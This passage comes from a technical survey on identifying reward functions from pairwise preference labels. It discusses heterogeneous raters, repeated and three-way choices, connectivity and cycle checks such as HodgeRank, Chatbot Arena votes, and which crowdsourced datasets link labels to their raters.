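| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

At least five items are needed to give enough equations. Zhang and colleagues prove that five or more are also sufficient if the data include every pair. The probabilities then determine both types' rewards and shares, and therefore the average reward, but not which type is labeled first.

To prove it, they rewrite the equations as polynomials. A theorem from algebraic geometry lets them find the number of solutions for almost all populations by checking one suitable example. Using computer algebra, they check an example with five items and find two solutions, which differ only in the order of the types. Each further item adds equations that are linear in its two unknown scores, so the result also holds for more than five items.

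Procaccia and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their own impossibility theorem, because Zhang and colleagues require enough items. The positive result is also generic, meaning it can have exceptions, but only on a set of measure zero. If we drew the types' rewards at random from a continuous distribution, we would get an exception with probability zero.

The proof covers only two types. By the same count, T types need at least 2T + 1 items, so three types need at least seven. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, though. The proof also assumes that both types are equally likely to judge every pair. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a practical number of labels would be enough to estimate the types. Language-model datasets rarely include all ten comparisons among five responses to a prompt, so the result is hard to apply to them without features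 that link the prompts.

### Opposite tastes and rankings of three

People's tastes may vary continuously instead of falling into a few types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to recover the distribution of weights from infinitely many raters who each give one label.

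Anonymous pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the raters' rewards. If half the raters have weights β and the other half −β, every pair has a choice probability of 0.5, whatever β is. More generally, two raters with exactly opposite weights look the same in anonymous data as two indifferent ones. Suppose 60% of raters add 1 to the reward for every 100 words and 40% subtract 1. For every pair of lengths, the pooled choice probability is the same as if 20% added 1 and 80% didn't care about length.

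Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows exceptions, including raters with exactly opposite tastes. With only two types of rater, exact opposites would be a coincidence. But they are to be expected if tastes follow a bell curve that spans zero, because many raters then have an exact opposite.

The two populations in the length example have the same average weight, 0.2, which follows from the shape of the logistic function. When the lengths differ by a very small amount z, a rater with weight β chooses the longer response with probability close to 1/2 + βz/4, so the pooled probability is about 1/2 plus z/4 times the average weight. If rewards are linear in known features, very close comparisons can therefore reveal the average weight even though the distribution remains unknown. The impossibility result for the average doesn't assume any such relationship between items' rewards.

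Suppose the reward differences at the start of this section came from a 100-word difference in length. If the lengths differed by only 10 words, the united population would choose the longer response with probability 0.510 and the split population with probability 0.497. Telling these two probabilities apart would take thousands of labels, and a slight tendency to pick whichever response comes first could hide the difference.

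Asking for the favourite of three responses works better. Here are the two populations from the length example, choosing among responses of 100, 200 and 300 words:

| Population | 200 over 100 words | Favourite: 100 words | Favourite: 200 words | Favourite: 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% like length, 40% dislike it | 0.546 | 32.0% | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| 20% like length, 80% indifferent | 0.546 | 28.5% | 31.6% | 40.0% |

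Raters with strong tastes in either direction tend to avoid the middle response, so its share shows how divided they are. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) under which one such choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of weights. It requires that:

- rewards are linear in the features, and raters choose according to the logistic model for several options;
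- the features of the responses vary freely in a region around zero;
- which responses a rater sees doesn't depend on their tastes;
- the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated rater made one choice, from either two or three phrases. An algorithm then alternated between estimating each rater's personality and training a language model for each personality. For the two opposite personalities, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% when raters chose between two phrases to 58.4% for both when they chose among three. For the third, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the raters' true personalities were known, accuracy was between 71% and 77%, so the algorithm was still far from fully recovering them. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice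 between two, which may explain some of the improvement.

### What does disagreement mean?

A split vote doesn't have to come from different tastes. The raters may be noisy, or they may have no preference and pick one item because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove exactly how much anonymous labels reveal about these possibilities, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any reward function. For each pair, they define:

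- μ, the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B;
- τ, the variance of this difference across raters, which measures lasting disagreement;
- α, the probability that a rater has no preference or would rather abstain.

If a rater with no preference picks either item with equal probability, anonymous forced choices identify only μ. α and τ can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if the choice probability is 0.6, then μ is 0.2, α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and τ can be as high as 0.96 when α is 0.

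Asking the same rater twice identifies τ. The probability that two different raters disagree, minus the probability that one rater gives two different answers, equals τ/2. The table includes a third population that also chooses A with probability 0.6:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers | Average reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.405 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
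| 80% at 1.09, 20% at −5 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Half at 2.16, half at −0.83 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Repeated labels show that the united raters are noisy and that the other two populations contain lasting disagreement, but they cannot identify α. If every rater were undecided on 80% of occasions and preferred A on the rest, their answers would look just like the united population's. An option to abstain identifies α but not τ, so identifying all three quantities requires both repeated labels and abstentions.

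The repeated answers must be independent given the rater's tastes. A rater who remembers the first answer may give it again, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theorems. They calculated how many labels are enough to judge whether τ and α exceed chosen thresholds. If both are 0.1 away from their thresholds, 95% confidence for a single pair requires about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 960 labels with an option to abstain. These are conservative bounds, but most datasets have only one label per pair, so an analyst would have to combine evidence from many pairs.

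#### Two labels linked to one rater

The table also shows that linking two labels doesn't identify the average reward. The two divided populations match in every column except the last, where their averages have opposite signs.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses linked labels to improve the approximation instead. If m is the average reward difference and V is its variance across raters, the pooled probability is approximately

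σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary reward modelling leaves out the last term. No standard estimator based on minimizing an average loss can recover V from anonymous labels, but linked labels give an estimate. The probability that a rater chooses A both times, minus the square of the probability of choosing A once, is the variance of the raters' choice probabilities. Dividing it by the square of the logistic function's slope at m gives an approximate V.

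For both divided populations, the corrected estimate nearest the original 0.405 is about 0.69. This is close to the true value for the evenly divided population but has the wrong sign for the population with a small, strongly opposed minority. The approximation works best when reward differences don't vary too much.

In practice, the two labels can be for different prompts. The analyst trains a model to predict pairs of answers by the same person, then uses it to estimate how likely someone would be to give the same answer twice. In a simulation with three types and 40 possible responses, the correction moved the trained policy away from the compromise response and towards the responses with the highest average reward. The paper doesn't report a test of this correction on a language model.

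### Comparing the remedies

Linking labels takes little more than a code number for each rater. Other remedies identify more, but they require new questions or stronger assumptions:

| Extra information | What it identifies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels from one rater | How much choice probabilities vary; the average reward only approximately | Independent answers given the rater's tastes |
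| Favourite of three | The distribution of weights | Linear rewards, known features that vary freely |
| Labels from every type | The average reward | Known types, a common scale |
| Two absolute questions | Mean and standard deviation of each response's reward | Normally distributed rewards, shared thresholds |

#### Labels from every type

If we know each rater's type and the types are equally common, we can collect one label from each type for every pair and keep only the unanimous results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B among these results equal the sum, over types, of each type's reward for A minus its reward for B. Dividing by the number of types gives the average reward difference.

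We can treat the split population as five types, four with a difference of 1.09 and one with −5. The probability that all five choose A is 0.0021, and the probability that all five choose B is 0.0040. The log-odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are therefore −0.64, and dividing by 5 gives the correct average difference of −0.13. But only 6 results in 1,000 are unanimous, so this method discards more than 99% of the data.

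Wasting labels is hard to avoid when training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types of rater, any loss used for this kind of training that recovers the best policy for the average reward must ignore every comparison on which raters disagree. Fitting a reward model to each type and averaging their outputs uses all the labels, but requires training and storing several models.

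The paper tested the unanimous method on chatbot responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average reward, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For language models trained directly on the comparisons, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. However, the simulation kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the unanimous dataset used far more judgements than the anonymous one.

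#### Absolute anchor questions

Raters can judge whether a single response reaches a fixed threshold instead of comparing two responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two thresholds. Suppose they are at rewards of 0 and 2, and a response passes the lower one with probability 0.841 and the higher one with probability 0.5. The standard normal CDF takes these values at 1 and 0. The standard deviation of the response's reward is then (2 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2, and its mean is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

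These answers identify the mean without any comparisons. If raters apply the same standard to every prompt, the answers also determine the constant for each prompt, which comparisons within prompts do not. But two probabilities determine the mean only because the method assumes a normal distribution, which would fit poorly if the raters formed two opposed camps. When predicting comparisons, the model also treats the rewards of two responses as independent, although a rater who likes one long response will probably like another.

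In the experiments, reward models and language-model judges supplied the threshold labels instead of people. With MultiPref as training data and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 80.4%, but accuracy on another benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. With HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, as training data, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P. The Bradley–Terry model didn't receive the judge's labels, so these gains may come from learning the judge's preferences as much as from better identification.

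### The case for a single pooled reward

A pooled reward is simple to train and can be a good approximation when raters differ mildly. If A's reward is 0.905 higher than B's for half the raters and 0.095 lower for the other half, the average difference is 0.405 and the pooled estimate is 0.381. Even in the experiment where raters had opposite preferences about length, the pooled reward model ordered nine out of ten pairs correctly.

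A developer could also reasonably aim to follow the majority instead of the average reward. This doesn't require knowing who gave which label, because anonymous labels are enough to identify which item most choices favour in each pair. But a reward function fitted to all the labels follows the Borda count, which can conflict with the majority.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this conflict disappears when exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Each result is then a win or a loss, so the Borda count depends only on the number of wins. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward reproduces it, and if one response beats all the others, that response gets the highest reward. In both cases some response never loses, so the fit needs a penalty to keep the rewards finite, but by Procaccia and colleagues' equation the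 penalty doesn't change the order.

In this theorem, only one rater labels each pair, so the majority label is that rater's choice. If 60% of people would choose A over B, a randomly chosen rater picks B 40% of the time, and the fitted reward then ranks B above A. The theorem therefore guarantees that the reward agrees with the labels, which may differ from what most people want.

When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the raters' labels with one majority vote before training. If the votes cover every pair, the fitted reward ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. In the earlier example with A, B and C, this rule ranks B first, then A, then C, regardless of how often each item appears in the data. Their average rewards have the same order. But in the split population the rule ranks A first, because a majority vote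 doesn't reflect how strongly the minority prefers B.

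## How can the conditions be checked on crowdsourced data?

An analyst can check most of the conditions with a file that lists the rater, the winner and the loser for each label. The order of the checks matters, because an early fault, such as a disconnected graph, changes what the later results mean. We can run them on an invented dataset of 125 labels, in which five raters judge responses to one prompt:

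| Raters | Pair | Labels | Wins for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A–B | 20 | 14 |
| 1 and 2 | B–C | 20 | 13 |
| 1 and 2 | A–C | 20 | 16 |
| 3 and 4 | D–E | 20 | 14 |
| 3 and 4 | E–F | 20 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | D–F | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | C*–D | 5 | 5 |

Where two raters share a row, each supplied half the labels. C* is the same response as C with an extra space at the end, and the file stores it as a separate entry.

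### Decide what counts as an item

The first step is to decide which entries are the same item. If C and C* count as two items, the graph has two components, {A, B, C} and {C*, D, E, F}. Merging C and C* connects the graph. Merging exact copies is safe, but merging near-copies assumes that they have the same reward.

The opposite mistake is to treat something as one item when its reward changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of competing language models. It simulates comparisons among four models as the prompts shift from one type of task to another. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. Removing D before the shift changes the final ranking, even though the comparison graph is connected with or without the removal. Each item in such data should be a model paired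 with a type of task, and the analyst then needs comparisons that link the two types.

### Find the components

A graph search can find the components. It marks any one item, then every item that somebody compared with a marked one, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. The marked items form one component. If some items are still unmarked, the search starts again from one of them to find the next component. The search time grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Once C and C* are merged, our dataset has one component, so a single reward function shared by equally reliable raters would be identified up to a shift.

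Removing old models from a leaderboard can disconnect its comparison graph. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates 2,000 comparisons among seven models. When every model could be compared with every other, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When restrictions on which models could be compared disconnected the graph, the software still returned a complete ranking, but four of the seven models were in the wrong positions. Chatbot Arena listed 47 models as retired, and the paper found another 205 that the site had almost stopped showing to voters.

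The paper concludes only that Chatbot Arena's graph could become disconnected. An older set of votes seems well connected. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the votes on 129 models up to August 2024 and found 2,650 pairs of models with at least 50 decisive votes, so each model was in about 41 such pairs on average.

Educational testers face the same problem. A many-facet Rasch model puts examinees, examiners and tasks on one log-odds scale. If one group of examiners marks one group of examinees and a second group marks the rest, the model cannot separate examiners' strictness from examinees' ability. Facets, a program for fitting these models, warns the user if the data contain such disconnected subsets.

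### Look for one-sided results and weak links

The next check uses the graph of wins, with arrows from winners to losers. An item's strongly connected component contains the item itself and every other item that it can reach by following the arrows and that can also reach it. Our dataset has two such components, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, because C won all five of its comparisons with D. The distance between the two groups therefore has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Unlike a missing edge, this problem could disappear with more labels on the same pair.

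We can then check for single points of failure by deleting each pair in turn, then each rater's labels in turn, and recounting the components each time. In our dataset, the graph splits only when we delete the pair C–D or rater 5's labels. Any inference about how A, B and C compare with D, E and F therefore depends on five answers from one person. If rater 5 misread the instructions, we could not tell from the other labels.

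The algebraic connectivity, λ₂, detects weak links that involve more than one pair. It is 3.0 here, while the maximum for 125 labels on six items is 50. The effective resistance between A and F is 0.27, so even if C and D had each won some of their comparisons, the standard error of the difference between A and F would be at least 1.0.

The Python library NetworkX has functions for all the graph checks so far except the one that deletes raters, which needs a short loop. With 4,000 raters and 250,000 comparisons, the loop takes about a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

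### Test the rank for reliabilities, then each rater's own graph

If raters may differ in reliability, the analyst builds the Jacobian described earlier, with one row per cell, and computes its entries from random rewards and reliabilities. Our dataset has five raters and six items, so the rank must be 5 + 6 − 2 = 9. The rank is only 7, even though there are 13 cells.

Raters 1 and 2 put A, B and C on one scale, and raters 3 and 4 put D, E and F on another, but no rater links the units of the two scales, so their ratio is undetermined. Rater 5 compares C with D, but we don't know this rater's reliability, so the distance between the groups is also undetermined. In a larger dataset, the vectors that the Jacobian maps to zero show which rewards and reliabilities can still vary.

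Twenty more labels would repair both faults, provided A and F have different rewards. Rater 1 and rater 3 would each compare A with F ten times. Their answers would show how reliable the two raters are relative to each other, which links the units. The same labels would then give the distance between the groups.

If raters may have different rewards, the component search has to be repeated on each rater's labels alone. Raters 1 and 2 each connect A, B and C, raters 3 and 4 each connect D, E and F, and rater 5 connects only C and D. We could learn how rater 1 ranks A, B and C, but nothing about what rater 1 thinks of D. The 20 extra labels repair the other faults but not this one:

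| Check | 125 labels | With 20 more on A–F |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 1 | 1 |
| Strongly connected components of the wins | 2 | 1, if F wins at least once |
| Pairs whose removal splits the graph | C–D | none |
| Raters whose removal splits the graph | rater 5 | none |
| Algebraic connectivity | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Rank of the Jacobian (9 needed) | 7 | 9 |
| Raters who connect all six items | 0 | 0 |

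Without the raters' names, an analyst could still find the components, the one-sided results, the weak pairs and λ₂, but could not run the checks that involve individual raters.

### Check the features

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst can build a matrix in which each row contains the feature differences for one compared pair. The weights are identified if the rank of this matrix equals the number of features. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how unevenly the data determine the weights. It depends on the features' units, so the features should first be put on comparable scales.

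Suppose responses A to F contain 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 correct facts and have 500, 410, 300, 290, 200 and 110 words. The reward has one weight for the number of correct facts and one for length in hundreds of words. The rank is 2, so the original 125 labels identify both weights. But responses with more facts are almost always longer, and the condition number is 29 when each row counts once per label. The standard error of the weight on length is at least 1.9. The sum of the two weights is estimated much more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.16.

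Adding the A–F labels would hardly help, because A also has both more facts and more words than F. Comparing A with a 300-word version that keeps all five facts would be better. Twenty such comparisons would lower the condition number to 3.6 and the standard error of the weight on length to about 0.22. For a neural network, the connectivity degree of Pukdee and colleagues serves a similar purpose to the condition number.

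### Test the cycles

All these checks assume that some model is correct and test whether the data determine its parameters. The cycle test instead checks whether a single Bradley–Terry reward function fits the data. Under that model, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to C.

Suppose half the raters have a reward gap of 3 between A and B and no gap between B and C. For the other half, the gaps are 0 and 3. Everyone's reward for A is therefore 3 higher than for C. The pooled probability of choosing A over B is (0.953 + 0.5)/2 = 0.726, or log-odds of 0.98. The log-odds of B over C are also 0.98. These sum to 1.95, but the log-odds of A over C are 3, so no single reward function fits the pooled preferences.

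With a limited number of labels, the sum will never match exactly. The variances of the estimated log-odds add around the cycle. In this example, the expected mismatch of 1.05 is 1.8 standard errors with 100 labels per pair and 2.6 with 200. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would need somewhat more than 100 labels per pair for a good chance of noticing the problem.

The same idea works for a whole graph. Fit one set of rewards to all the log-odds by weighted least squares, square each pair's residual, divide it by that pair's variance, and add up the results. If the model is correct and every pair has many labels, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For a connected graph, its degrees of freedom are

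number of compared pairs − (number of items − 1),

which is the number of independent cycles. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out, four items have six pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model describes them with only three parameters. Comparing all six pairs therefore gives three ways to catch the model out.

If the graph is a tree, it has no cycles, so the residuals are all zero. Singh and Davidov prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) that the test then has no power. They work mainly with comparisons that have a numerical result, such as the winning margin in a basketball game. They found persistent cycles among the teams in National Basketball Association data.

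They also show that the test can miss faults in large datasets. Pairs with many comparisons dominate the total, and a few inconsistent triangles can go undetected among thousands of consistent ones. If every pair of K items has the same number of comparisons, the test has a useful chance of detecting inconsistency only when the average squared inconsistency per pair is at least of the order of 1/K. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) also develops a test of whether a dataset fits the model.

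### Locate the inconsistency with HodgeRank

A large total shows that something is wrong but not where. HodgeRank, a method introduced by Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, splits the log-odds into three parts:

- a consistent part, which comes from a single set of rewards;
- a local part, which consists of inconsistencies around triangles of compared items;
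- a harmonic part, which is consistent around every triangle but not around some longer cycle.

The method treats each pair's log-odds as a flow from one item to the other. Least squares finds the rewards whose differences come closest to these flows, and the residual contains the other two parts.

In the example with two halves, the observed log-odds are 0.98, 0.98 and 3. If the three pairs count equally, least squares spreads the mismatch of 1.05 evenly, and the fitted differences are 1.33, 1.33 and 2.65. The residual is 0.35 on each pair, and the squared residuals add up to only 3.4% of the sum of squared log-odds. The order of the items is right, but the fitted rewards give a probability of 0.79 that raters choose A over B, while the actual probability is 0.73.

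With only three items, all the inconsistency is local. If raters instead compare A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A but not A–C or B–D, there are no triangles, so any inconsistency is harmonic and testing only triangles would miss it. If raters compare every pair, there is no harmonic part, and checking the triangles is enough.

Jiang and colleagues use the split to judge how far to trust a ranking. If the inconsistency is mostly local, the ranking may be unreliable for items close together in it but reliable for items far apart. For example, food critics' combined preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all the critics prefer the second group to the first.

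They call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Singh and Davidov note that it came without a formal rule for when a residual is too large, and their tests supply one. Finding the rewards for n items takes at most about n³ operations, but separating local from harmonic inconsistency can take about n⁹ if the graph is dense. This separation takes far fewer operations when the data are sparse.

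### What does a failed cycle test mean?

A failed test rejects the pooled model but doesn't identify the cause. In our example, the cause was different reward functions, but data from raters who all share one reward function could also fail. With the Cauchy link, for example, log-odds of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C would imply log-odds of 1.63 for A over C, not the 2 that the pooled model predicts. The test can also fail if raters differ in reliability and judge different pairs, or if their attention varies from pair to pair.

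Knowing which rater gave each answer can help narrow down why the test failed. In our example, the test passes within each half, because 3 + 0 and 0 + 3 both equal 3, which suggests that the halves have different rewards or reliabilities. If the test failed for every rater separately, the link function or varying attention would be a more likely explanation. But the test only works on a single rater if that rater has judged every pair in a cycle many times.

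Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the raters are alike. If half of them have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, all the pooled log-odds are zero, so they also sum to zero around the cycle.

The test fails on data from Chatbot Arena, and the cause remains uncertain. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against those opponents. If one score per model were enough, the slope between the two would be 1.

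| Relationship between the two models | Slope |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 |
| Same laboratory, different generation | 1.10 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.23 |
| Versions of the same model | 1.28 |

Votes between related models were more one-sided than their results against other models implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, compared with an expected 60.3%.

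Similarity could explain this, because two versions of a model share most of their habits, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. Disagreement among voters could also produce the same pattern. If some voters like one laboratory's style and others dislike it, their disagreement pulls the pooled votes between that laboratory's models and other models towards 50%, but it doesn't affect votes between two models with the same style. Bakshi and colleagues say that the Arena data cannot separate the two explanations.

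Their results do count against limited attention as the main cause. Xing proposed limited attention to explain inconsistent Arena votes, and it implies that pairs that are hard to tell apart should look less decisive, but these pairs looked more decisive.

Correcting for ties and similarity barely changed the order of the models on the leaderboard. It had a larger effect on the odds between related models, which ordinary scores put about 9% too close to even. A laboratory that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one would therefore do better to look at the direct votes between the two. These results concern the average quality of whole models, so they do not show that a reward model for single responses has the same error.

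### What do the counts show for two crowdsourced datasets?

The two datasets that Shejole and colleagues used, FaceAge and the one on reading difficulty, record who made each comparison. We can compare their sizes with the minimum number of cells for each case:

| | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Average comparisons per rater | 61 | 19 |
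| Minimum for one shared reward | 9,149 | 471 |
| Minimum with differing reliabilities | 13,239 | 1,094 |
| Minimum with unrelated rewards | 37.4 million | 293,904 |

Both datasets have enough comparisons to identify a reward that all raters share, even if some raters are more reliable than others. They have far too few to identify a separate, unrelated reward for each rater, because each rater would have to judge at least 9,149 pairs of faces or 471 pairs of passages to connect all the items.

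The counts alone don't show that the pooled graphs are connected. All 11,763 comparisons of passages could be among just 154 of the 472 passages, leaving the other 318 with none. The counts also need checking, because *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021), the paper that introduced FaceAge, lists the reading dataset with 491 items and 13,856 pairs.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov drew the FaceAge pairs at random and made sure that the graph was connected. They had about six times as many pairs as the (n log n)/2 that random selection needs, and each photo appears in about 55 comparisons on average. If the choices were close to even, the typical standard error of a reward difference would be about 0.4. The actual error must be larger, because many pairs have an obvious answer.

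A connected graph doesn't guarantee a finite estimate. The youngest-looking face could easily have lost all of its 55 or so comparisons, so the analyst should also check the graph of wins.

#### When the analyst uses only part of the data

Pavlichenko and Ustalov also ranked the faces within ten-year age bands, and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than a random ranking in four of the six bands. They suggest two reasons: faces of similar age are hard to compare, and the graph within a band is not connected.

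The second reason probably explains little. If the pairs were random, a photo would have nine or ten comparisons within its band, and fewer than one photo per band would be expected to have none. One-sided results are a more likely problem. Even if all the faces in a band looked equally old, more than ten photos would win every comparison by luck. These photos have no finite estimate, so they tend to rise to the top of the ranking, and the score that Pavlichenko and Ustalov used depended only on the top ten. An analyst who selects part of a dataset should therefore repeat both graph checks on that part.

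#### What each rater saw

Each rater's graph is much sparser than the pooled graph. A rater who compared 61 random pairs drawn from 9,150 photos would see about 122 different faces, and on average fewer than one face would appear twice. A typical rater's graph therefore consists of about 60 separate pairs. It shows which face in each pair the rater thought was older, but almost nothing about how the rater would compare faces from different pairs.

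The averages also hide differences between raters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that FaceAge workers judged different numbers of pairs, and simulates 50 raters who make 5,000 comparisons in total. Recovery of the pooled ranking hardly changed when half the raters judged 5 pairs each and the other half judged 195. This uneven split would make a large difference to recovering each rater's own reward, because a rater with 5 comparisons can connect at most six items.

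FaceAge also has only one label per pair. The pooled graph contains 241,100 independent cycles, but the cycle test as described above cannot use them because a single label gives infinite log-odds. One can instead add a few parameters to the Bradley–Terry model, such as one reliability per rater, and see whether the larger model predicts new labels better.

Control questions could provide the missing overlap. FaceAge workers answered one on every page, drawn from 200 pairs of faces more than 20 years apart in age. At about 20 pages per worker, they gave roughly 80,000 control answers, or 400 per pair. These answers would help identify workers who click at random, but would be less useful for measuring how well raters distinguish similar faces. A designer could measure that by including some harder pairs among the repeated questions.

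### Which preference datasets name their raters?

Before downloading a dataset to study differences between raters, an analyst should find out whether it shows which labels came from the same person and whether several people judged the same pair. Public datasets differ on both points:

| Dataset | Links labels from the same rater | Several raters per pair |
|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | yes | no |
| MultiPref | yes | yes, four labels per pair |
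| PRISM | yes | no |
| Chatbot Arena votes to August 2024 | yes | yes for models |
| HH-RLHF | no | no |

MultiPref is the most useful of these for studying disagreement. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped its labels by annotator, and each label also records whether the preference was clear or slight. But its comparisons are spread over 5,323 prompts, which the reward model has to connect through shared features.

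PRISM identifies which choices came from the same participant, but each participant wrote their own prompts, so two people never judged the same pair of answers. The public HH-RLHF files pair each preferred conversation with a rejected one but don't identify who chose between them. An analyst can use these files to fit a pooled reward but not to estimate raters' reliabilities or individual rewards.

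Bakshi and colleagues estimated uncertainty in the Arena votes by resampling voters, which requires data that show which votes came from the same voter. Thousands of people may have judged the same two models, but usually on different prompts. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the choice of items at the start of the procedure. There is a great deal if the items are models and very little if they are individual answers.
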